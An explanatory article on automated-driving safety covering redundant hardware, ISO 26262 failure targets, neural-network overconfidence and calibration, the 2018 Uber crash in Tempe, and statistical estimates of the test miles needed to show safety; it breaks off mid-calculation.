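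A cheaper option is a single processor with built-in checks, such as error-detecting codes and a timer that trips if the program hangs. Brasileiro cites one such design that caught an estimated 99% or more of errors. Comparing two processors can catch more, provided they fail independently. But a comparator only tests whether two results agree. If both processors run the same faulty program or read the same faulty sensor, they will agree on a wrong answer and the unit will output it.

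Designers can add a plausibility check, which tests a result against other knowledge about the world. The lecture slides *10 dependable architectures* (2017) give the example of comparing a vehicle's wheel speed with its GPS speed. According to the slides, such a check can fail by rejecting a legitimate value that nobody foresaw, such as a flight altitude below sea level, or by accepting a wrong but plausible value.

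### Steering and braking without a mechanical backup

In a car with ordinary power steering, a fail-silent controller is enough. When the controller cuts the motor, the steering gets heavy, but a steel column still joins the steering wheel to the road wheels. Likewise, if the brake booster fails, the driver can still push fluid to the brakes by pressing the pedal harder.

*By-wire* systems replace mechanical or hydraulic connections with sensors, computers and motors, though several manufacturers kept such a connection as a backup. In 2001 Mercedes-Benz introduced a brake-by-wire system in which a computer set the pressure at each wheel based on how hard the driver pressed the pedal. If the electronics failed, valves reconnected the pedal to the front brakes, so the driver could still stop, but with more effort and over a longer distance. In 2004 Mercedes recalled about 680,000 cars because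 the system could switch to this backup. Nissan's Infiniti Q50, launched in 2013, steers by wire but has a steering column with a clutch that closes if the electronics shut down.

Tesla's Cybertruck has no steering column mechanically linking the steering wheel to the road wheels, so its driver couldn't steer if the electronics stopped working. A driverless car has the same problem even if it has a complete column and a hydraulic brake pedal, because nobody is there to use them.

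Steering of this kind has to be fail-operational. Designers can achieve this by installing two fail-silent units, each with its own motor (or its own windings in a shared motor), power supply and data connection. When one unit shuts itself down, the other continues to steer. Powell (1991), in *Fail-Silent Hardware for Distributed Systems*, gives the general rule that to survive K failures, a system needs K + 1 copies of a node if every node is fail-silent, but 3K + 1 if nodes can fail arbitrarily. For one failure, that means two copies instead of four. Each fail-silent copy may itself contain two processors, which would reduce the saving, but the rest of the system becomes much simpler because it can trust any message it receives.

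Another way is to run three processors and use the majority result. The steering then continues through the first failure without interruption. Brasileiro warns that the voting can hide a processor's failure. The car then drives on normally with two processors, and if another one fails, there may be no majority left. A system with redundant parts therefore needs to report every failure, even one that doesn't affect the driving.

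Designers also have to decide how much performance must remain after a failure. US aviation rules require that an airliner with a single failure in its brakes can still stop within twice the normal braking distance. For a driverless car, the equivalent might be enough steering and braking to reach the side of the road.

### Targets for cars and airliners

ISO 26262 is the main standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems in cars. It sorts hazards into four classes, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), according to how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well a driver could control it. Class A is the least strict and D the most strict. Losing steering at speed would normally be class D.

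In the hardware part of the standard, ISO (2018) sets out three measures for random failures, which are those that occur at unpredictable times as parts degrade. Two are shares:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that are dangerous on their own and not covered) / (total fault rate)

latent-fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that stay hidden) / (rate of all the remaining faults)

The third is the *probabilistic metric for random hardware failures*, an absolute rate of dangerous failures per hour.

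| Class | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10⁻⁸ |

A latent fault does no harm by itself. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, gives the example of a fault in the detection circuit. The car drives normally, but the next fault in the main circuit will go unnoticed.

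Suppose the parts of a steering controller together have 500 faults per billion hours. At 99% coverage, five of these would be dangerous and undetected, which is half the ASIL D limit. A more complicated controller with 2,000 faults per billion hours would have 20 at the same coverage, twice the limit. A designer therefore has to meet both the coverage percentage and the limit on the absolute rate.

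Engineers can measure a chip's coverage by simulating its faults. *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes a tool that injects one defect at a time into a circuit and records whether a safety-related function fails. The result is a percentage, with each defect weighted by its likelihood.

*Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) explains that the current edition of the standard expresses the absolute rate as an average over the system's operating life. An average can hide ageing, because if the rate climbs steadily from zero, a system that just meets the target has twice the permitted rate at the end of its life.

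The ASIL D limit is about 36 times lower than the US road death rate, which is 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour. At that speed, Americans drive about 110 billion hours a year, so if one function in every vehicle failed at the limiting rate, there would still be about 1,100 dangerous failures a year. Many of these would harm nobody, but a car has more than one such function.

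Aviation's best-known safety target is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The US aviation regulator's *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024) applies it to each *catastrophic failure condition*, meaning one that would kill at least two people and usually destroy the aircraft. Less severe conditions may be more frequent, up to about 10⁻⁷ per hour for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour began as a rough estimate. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that a new airliner's systems should cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million flight hours. To spare engineers from adding up every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave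 each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA doesn't treat this figure as exact. It may accept a calculated rate three times higher, since data on component failures are seldom precise, and it says that a calculation alone is generally not enough. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely.

The aviation figure is a tenth of the ASIL D limit, but the two aren't directly comparable because the aviation figure covers events that kill several people, while the ASIL D limit covers any failure that violates a car's safety requirement, whether or not a crash follows.

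### Two channels and a shared cause

Few single electronic units come near these rates on their own, so designers rely on redundancy. Take two steering channels that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If both are working at the start of an hour and they fail independently, the chance that both fail within it is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which would satisfy even the aviation target. Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared connector. The rate of losing both becomes

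10⁻¹⁰ + 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

This is about 2,000 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. The 2% is only an assumption, but the table shows that it affects the result far more than the other numbers do.

| Design | Independent failures, per hour | Shared causes, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, 2% shared | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A third channel, with the same shared causes | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
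| Two channels, each ten times more reliable | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two channels, 0.1% shared | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |

Adding a third channel would not help. To get below the ASIL D limit, the designers would have to reduce the shared portion to less than 0.1%, for example by separating the wiring and power supplies. They would also need evidence that they had succeeded, and a portion that small is very hard to measure.

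The FAA counts any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure, which avoids relying on such a percentage. The failure of two channels through a shared weakness therefore counts as one failure, and the ban on catastrophic single failures applies to it. The FAA's list of possible shared causes includes leaking fluids, local fires, loss of electrical power, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

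Hidden faults weaken redundancy too. If the second channel is a backup that the car tests only every 1,000 hours, it will on average have been running for 500 hours since its last test, and the chance that it has already failed is about 0.5%. The rate of losing both channels, even with full independence, is then

10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

or 500 times the original figure. For this reason, one way to satisfy the FAA is to keep the failure rate of a hidden fault, multiplied by the time it can go unnoticed, at or below one in 1,000. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, that allows 100 hours between tests. A car can do much better by testing the backup every time it starts.

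### Assumptions, and two recalls

All these calculations assume that engineers know how a part can fail. The FAA warns that the usual part-by-part analysis covers only the dominant failure modes. It gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in a monitored signal's path, which can defeat the monitor that should have caught it.

Calculations based on failure rates assume that those rates can be measured, which becomes harder as parts get more reliable. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures, not the number of parts tested. NIST notes that a test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of 1,000 do. Manufacturers therefore make parts fail sooner, often with heat, and use the results to estimate the failure rate under normal conditions. The estimate can depend heavily on the chemistry they assume. In NIST's example, running a part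 at 125°C instead of 25°C speeds up failure by a factor of 133 or 17,597, depending on the energy needed to start the reaction that damages it. A thousand hours at 125°C would then be equivalent to about 15 years or 2,000 years at 25°C.

The rupture of Takata's airbag inflators is an extreme example of a failure that took years to appear. The inflators filled the airbag by burning ammonium nitrate, which years of heat and humidity could break down. The degraded propellant could then burn too fast, burst its metal container and throw fragments at the driver or passenger. Manufacturers recalled about 67 million inflators in the United States, where ruptures killed at least 28 people. In 2016 NHTSA announced that inflators from some Honda and Acura cars of model years 2001 to 2003 had a rupture rate as high as 50% in tests.

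A constant failure rate estimated from new inflators would not have predicted this. The fault was also latent, because a car's airbag computer checks the electrical circuit to the inflator but not the condition of the propellant. The warning light therefore stayed off until a crash set off the airbag.

General Motors' faulty ignition switch instead caused failures that should have been independent to happen together. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, the switch turned too easily, and a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position. This stalled the engine, cut the power assistance to the steering and disabled the airbags, so one cheap part could both cause a crash and leave the driver without an airbag. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars for the defect in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

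Takata's airbag inflators and GM's ignition switch both predate the first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, so neither case shows that the standard failed. But Takata chose the propellant and GM approved the switch, so these were design faults, present in every car that had the part, and the standard's targets for random failures wouldn't have covered them. ISO 26262 addresses design faults through requirements on how companies develop and check their products, and it sets no permitted rate for them.

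Finally, the calculations require a clear test for whether a part is faulty. For years, GM's engineers treated the stalls as an inconvenience for customers, since a driver could still steer and brake with more effort, and overlooked the link to the airbags. But the switch itself was easy to judge, because GM had specified how much force it should take to turn the key. An engineer approved the switch in 2002 even though it took less force than specified.

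## How learned components fail without warning

Engineers cannot check a neural network that labels objects against a complete specification, the way General Motors could check its ignition switch against a specified turning force, because nobody can write down the right output for every image a car's camera might record. When the network mislabels an object, engineers may also find no specific fault to repair.

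### From a camera frame to a wrong label

In an invented example, a network sorts objects into four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and road sign. A person crosses the road ahead carrying a large sheet of plywood that hides most of their body, and the training data had no such scene. One frame goes through the network like this:

1. The camera delivers the frame as a grid of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue.
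2. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. In the common *ReLU* design, it then replaces negative results with zero and passes the rest to the next layer.
3. The last layer produces a score for each class: 6.0 for vehicle, 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.0 for cyclist and 0.5 for road sign.
4. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a class with score z, the result is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the classes. Vehicle gets 97%.
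5. The network outputs "vehicle, 97%" in the same format as it would for a van.

The chip has done all of this arithmetic correctly, so the comparator in a fail-silent unit would pass the result.

The classifier follows these steps whether or not its training data included a similar image. Training moves the boundaries between classes until they separate most of the training examples correctly, but the boundaries also extend through regions that contained no examples. Every possible image, even one of random noise, therefore falls into some class.

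Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between scores. If all four scores were lower by 5, "vehicle" would still get 97%. The percentage means that "vehicle" scored much higher than the other three classes, and it doesn't measure how familiar the image is. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the car parts supplier Bosch, warns against reading softmax values as probabilities of being correct, because the calculation treats the fixed list of classes as covering everything on the road.

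A network's confidence can even rise as inputs move further from its training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the class scores are linear functions of the input. The scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top two scores normally grows linearly with the multiplier. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

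A pixel has a maximum brightness, so a real camera frame can only be a limited distance from the training data, and we can't use the theorem to predict how confident a network will be about the plywood. Developers can also reduce a network's confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to do this with about the same error rate on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class of a suitable form stops confidence in the original classes from growing in this way.

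### How confident networks are when they are wrong

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, an early study of this problem, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained networks on three standard collections of small images and recorded how confident the networks were in their wrong answers.

| Test images | Wrong answers | Mean confidence when wrong | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
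|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

The digit network's mean confidence was 91% on random noise and 92% on printed characters it had not been trained to read.

The last column is more encouraging. Although 80% is far too high for a wrong answer, right answers usually scored even higher, so a threshold can catch some of the errors, though it also produces false alarms. For the ten-class photographs, averaged over the possible thresholds, about 43% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 5% if answers were flagged at random. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this simple method as hard to beat.

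The method did worst on inputs that differed only slightly from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label the parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, then gave it text from blogs. Its mean confidence on the blog text was 93%, and its confidence scores separated blog words from newspaper words only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An image of a person behind a sheet of plywood is probably more like the blog text than like random noise, since most of the image shows an ordinary street.

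### Calibration, and what its average hides

A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

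ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

For 1,000 invented answers in three bins, it works out like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 882 | 98% | 1 point | 0.9 points |
| 80% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 5 points | 0.4 points |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points | 0.2 points |

The ECE is 1.5%. The *maximum calibration error*, which is the largest gap in any bin, is 10%.

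The best-known measurements come from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), in which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% on photographs in 100 classes, while a much older five-layer design had 4.85%. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen further than its accuracy. They suggest that this happens because a network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more certain of them. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other researchers confirmed some of these findings, but the figures describe the networks of 2017, not current ones.

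Guo and colleagues also found a simple correction, *temperature scaling*, which divides every score by the same number before the softmax step. Dividing by 2 in the plywood example lowers the confidence from 97% to 78%. Engineers choose the number that works best on examples they kept out of training. Temperature scaling cut the large network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It never changes which class scores highest, so the network would still classify the plywood as a vehicle.

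The correction depends on the car meeting the same mix of inputs as in the examples used to choose the number. Abrecht and colleagues point out that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data.

Calibration can also be perfect on average and very poor for a rare group. Suppose a network gives a million answers, each with 99% confidence, and 990,000 are correct. Its ECE is zero. But suppose 1,000 of the images show people lying in the road, and the network is correct on only 200 of those. Its confidence for that group is 79 points too high, yet its overall accuracy is still 99% because it is correct on 99.08% of the other images.

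Even if the model got all 1,000 wrong, the ECE would change by less than 0.1 points, because those answers carry only a thousandth of the weight. The maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin, would also miss the problem, because bins group answers by confidence and the dangerous answers here share a bin with 999,000 ordinary ones. Engineers would find the problem only if they thought to test the model's answers about people lying in the road as a separate group.

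Robotaxis rely on low confidence as the signal to call for remote help. Koopman regards deciding when to call as an unsolved problem, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they handle badly.

### Different causes, different repairs

A wrong label with high confidence can have several causes, and collecting more data doesn't cure all of them.

The simplest cause is an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one from conditions that the training data didn't cover. Koopman imagines a system trained on dry and wet roads. A flooded road lies far outside both groups. A damp road lies between them, and the system might treat it as fully dry or fully wet. Driving in the missing conditions and adding the data to the training set may fix either case.

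Other inputs fall within the conditions that engineers meant to cover but are so rare that the sample missed them. Koopman's example is a road that is slippery in dry weather, perhaps from spilled oil or sand. Another season of ordinary driving might not include such a road, so engineers may have to stage one. It is also harder for a monitor to detect, because a road with a film of oil can look much like any other dry road.

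A situation can be new even when every element in it is familiar. For example, a student might be waiting at a street corner in a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign. The training data included many students and many stop signs, but those examples don't determine whether the car should stop. Adding examples of this T-shirt might not help the car handle a stop sign on a backpack.

Very small changes to a familiar input can also make a network give the wrong answer. In *Rethinking the maturity of artificial intelligence in safety-critical settings*, Cummings describes researchers who put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a network read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Others got a wrong answer by changing a single pixel in an image. These researchers searched for changes that would cause errors, so their results don't show how often sunlight or dirt has the same effect. But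 Abrecht and colleagues report that even in ordinary video, a detector can find an object in one frame and miss it in the next although little in the scene has changed.

Finally, the network may have learned errors in its training labels. If annotators label everyone on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, the network will learn to do the same. This error matters because scooters move much faster than people on foot, but a test set labeled the same way will not reveal it.

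The training objective can also fail to reflect how dangerous a mistake is. A common choice, *cross-entropy*, penalises each answer by −ln(q), where q is the confidence given to the correct class. If a network gives "person" only 1% confidence for an image of a person, the penalty is 4.6 whether the other 99% went to "cyclist" or to "empty road", although the second mistake is far more likely to kill someone. Developers can give such mistakes extra weight, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that emphasising rare, critical cases may reduce performance on common ones.

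### What a wrong answer does to the car

Whether a wrong label is dangerous depends on how the rest of the car responds to it. Researchers can study this response by *fault injection*, which means inserting errors on purpose and observing the result. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues simulated a car crossing a one-way street while five vehicles with the right of way approached from the side. They ran the simulation 8,695 times without inserted errors and 9,661 times with them.

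The study altered the list of objects that the perception system passes to the software that controls the car, without testing a neural network. It therefore shows how much harm a given kind of error can do, but not how often real networks make it.

| Inserted error | Odds of a collision, compared with no inserted error |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing from the list | 5.20 times |
| The car gets no data from a 40° to 60° strip of its view | 4.92 times |
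| All positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 times |
| The list includes a vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 times |
| The list is 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.81 times |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

Overall, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high with the error module switched on. Only about 1% of runs without the module ended in a collision, so the collision rate was also about three times as high. Failures to detect vehicles increased collisions the most, because the control software can't distinguish an undetected vehicle from an empty road.

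These ratios probably understate the effect of a lasting error. In half of the test conditions, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the simulator inserted a lasting error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, it inserted one in 18% of those runs, so about two-fifths of all runs in the "with errors" group contained no error.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that the car's smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. This is weaker evidence because changing the chance of an inserted error greatly affected collisions but barely affected distance, which suggests that switching on the module may have changed something else in the simulation.

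The control software was deliberately simple and had only one task, choosing a gap in traffic. A production car would compare several sensors and track objects over time, which could reduce the effect of many of these errors. The car that crashed in Tempe, Arizona, had such defences, but they did little to help.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental ADS, had cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light. An operator supervised it from behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The ADS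 reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
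| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Developers usually give classification to a learned component, and here the classification was wrong or unstable for more than four seconds. But "bicycle" was at least partly right, and a car doesn't need to detect that someone is pushing a bicycle in order to brake for it.

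Programmed rules turned the unstable labels into a wrong prediction. Whenever the classification changed, the ADS stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the ADS treated her as a new object with no known movement. It then gave a vehicle or bicycle the goal of following its lane, and gave an "other" object no goal. It also had no road-crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing path if it classified someone as a pedestrian for long enough.

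When the label first became "bicycle", the car was roughly 160 feet from the point of impact and still had time to stop. Even with Uber's limits on how hard the ADS could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, the car needed about 140 feet to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

The ADS recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. Another rule then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, the ADS calculated that it still couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limits. In that situation, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

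The car's earlier failure to predict the pedestrian's path mattered more than the one second for which it suppressed braking, although the suppression has received much of the attention. Removing the suppression alone would have achieved little. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits at the time, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which would have lowered the speed to about 23 mph.

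Uber added the delay to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. Such false alarms are a real problem. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* mentions 758 complaints to NHTSA about Tesla cars braking for no apparent reason. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

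Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated driving system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was the last safeguard. She looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and didn't look up until one second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, which she may have made because drugs had impaired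 her judgement.

The Tempe crash doesn't fit well with Koopman's definition, under which any mistake that an ADS makes without an equipment defect is an edge case, something that its training covered too thinly. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators sometimes encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. No amount of training data would have changed the rule that discarded an object's history.

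Uber later changed that rule. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the crash data through the September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than four seconds left. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the change to the tracking rule contributed.

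### Warnings that a car can use

As Tempe shows, software can fail silently even without a neural network. Cummings gives the Boeing 737 MAX as another example of immature software in a safety-critical system. In two crashes that killed 346 people, its flight-control software worked as programmed, pushing the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

Conventional software is easier to repair, however. An Uber engineer could find the rule that discarded an object's history, change it, and expect the change to apply to every object. A neural network has no such rule, so its developers can retrain it and test it again, but they can't tell by inspecting the change which other outputs it has affected.

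Some networks can also give useful estimates of their own uncertainty. One method runs the same image through a network several times with different parts randomly switched off. If the outputs differ, the input may be unfamiliar. Abrecht and colleagues caution that these estimates also come from learned components and can be wrong for the same reasons as the labels.

Comparing frames over time provides a separate check. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in ten consecutive frames only once in 10 billion times. But neighbouring frames, like redundant steering channels, can fail from a shared cause. If 1% of misses have a cause that lasts for all ten frames, the figure becomes one in 1,000. In Tempe the errors did vary from moment to moment, and the changing labels were a sign that the system hadn't reliably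 identified what it was tracking. But Uber's software discarded its earlier measurements each time the label changed.

Different sensors can also reveal each other's mistakes. Lidar measures the distance to a sheet of plywood even if the camera network mislabels it. The benefit depends on how the software resolves disagreements. In March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, drove into the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus's rear was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected its data.

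## How much driving it takes to show that a failure is rare

Nobody can inspect a neural network for every mistake it might make, so much of the evidence that an ADS is safe has to come from driving. A fleet that drives a long way without killing anyone gives some evidence that deaths are rare. We can use elementary statistics to calculate how far it has to drive before that evidence is strong.

### Miles without a failure

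Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of a mile without one. If F is the same for every mile and the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is Rⁿ.

Suppose a company wants to show that F is below some limit. A car exactly at the limit might still have a clean record by luck, so the company has to drive far enough to make such luck unlikely. For 95% confidence, it drives until a car at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. For any confidence C:

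Rⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When F is small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3. At 95% confidence the formula therefore shrinks to the *rule of three*:

n ≈ 3/F

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once per million miles, a fleet has to drive three million miles without one. More generally, n miles without a failure support the claim that the rate is below 3/n per mile. A fleet that has one failure can still show that the rate is below one per million miles, but it needs 4.7 million miles in total. With two failures, it needs 6.3 million.

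"95% confidence" means that a car worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record. This is different from a 95% chance that the car is safe, which can't be calculated without also estimating how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

### RAND's estimates

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied this formula to US roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

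This is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If deaths occur, the fleet's record gives an estimate of their rate, but the number in a fixed distance varies by chance. When x deaths are expected, the 95% range extends about 1.96√x on either side, or a fraction 1.96/√x of the estimate. Reducing that fraction to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

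Showing that a car is better than human drivers requires enough miles for the difference between the two rates to stand out from chance:

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the car's true rate. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, the required distance is 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, but a fleet that drove that far would have only a 50% chance of showing the improvement.

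| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

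All of these figures assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same during the test, and that we know the human rate exactly. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the human rate is uncertain. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and human driving has become safer over the decades. Allowing for this would raise the distances further.

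A bigger improvement takes far fewer miles to show. If a car's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, an exact calculation shows that about 580 million miles would give the same 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Fleets are also now larger than the hundred cars RAND assumed. In a June update, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace it would cover 275 million miles in 16 months and 580 million in under three years, though 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

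### The same problem in aircraft software

Two papers from 1993 had reached much the same conclusion about aircraft and other critical software. RAND cites neither, and the system-safety specialist Ladkin (2025) complains about the omission in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy of such a system would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They thought the cost of these systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

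The human death rate on roads is a less demanding target than the failure rate that Butler and Finelli wanted to demonstrate, because at 30 miles per hour it is about 3,600 times as high per hour. A company can also afford thousands of robotaxis, since they earn money while they collect the evidence.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could predict when a program will be reliable enough by extending the trend in its failure rate after each repair. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each bug is rarer than the one before, so nearly all of the time would be spent waiting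 for the final few.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in Bayesian terms. Take an assessor who has no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After t miles without a failure, the assessor's probability of driving another s miles without one is

t / (t + s)

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a failure therefore has only a 50% chance of driving another 100 million without one. For a 95% chance of driving the next 100 million without a failure, it would need to have already driven 1.9 billion failure-free miles.

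In the exchange that prompted Ladkin's post, Koopman called the RAND paper dated because later researchers had explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin replied that neither its questions nor its answers were dated, and that a Bayesian version would give similar results. Ladkin is right about the arithmetic, but Bayesian results can differ a lot from RAND's, depending on what the assessor believed before the test.

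### What prior evidence adds

An assessor usually knows something about a car before it goes on the road. A Bayesian calculation expresses that knowledge as a probability distribution, called the *prior*, and updates it with the test record. When the record contains few deaths or none, the result depends heavily on the prior, so if the prior was chosen for mathematical convenience, the result may rest on assumptions that nobody has justified.

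*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by asking the assessor for only one or two beliefs, then using whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to RAND's problem. The assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, set at a hundredth of the human death rate p, and wants to prove that the car's death rate is no higher than p.

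In the worst case, a car that misses the goal has a death rate just above p, which makes it too dangerous to accept but as hard as possible to expose by testing. Each clean mile then shifts the odds slightly towards the car that met the goal, and the distance needed for 95% probability is

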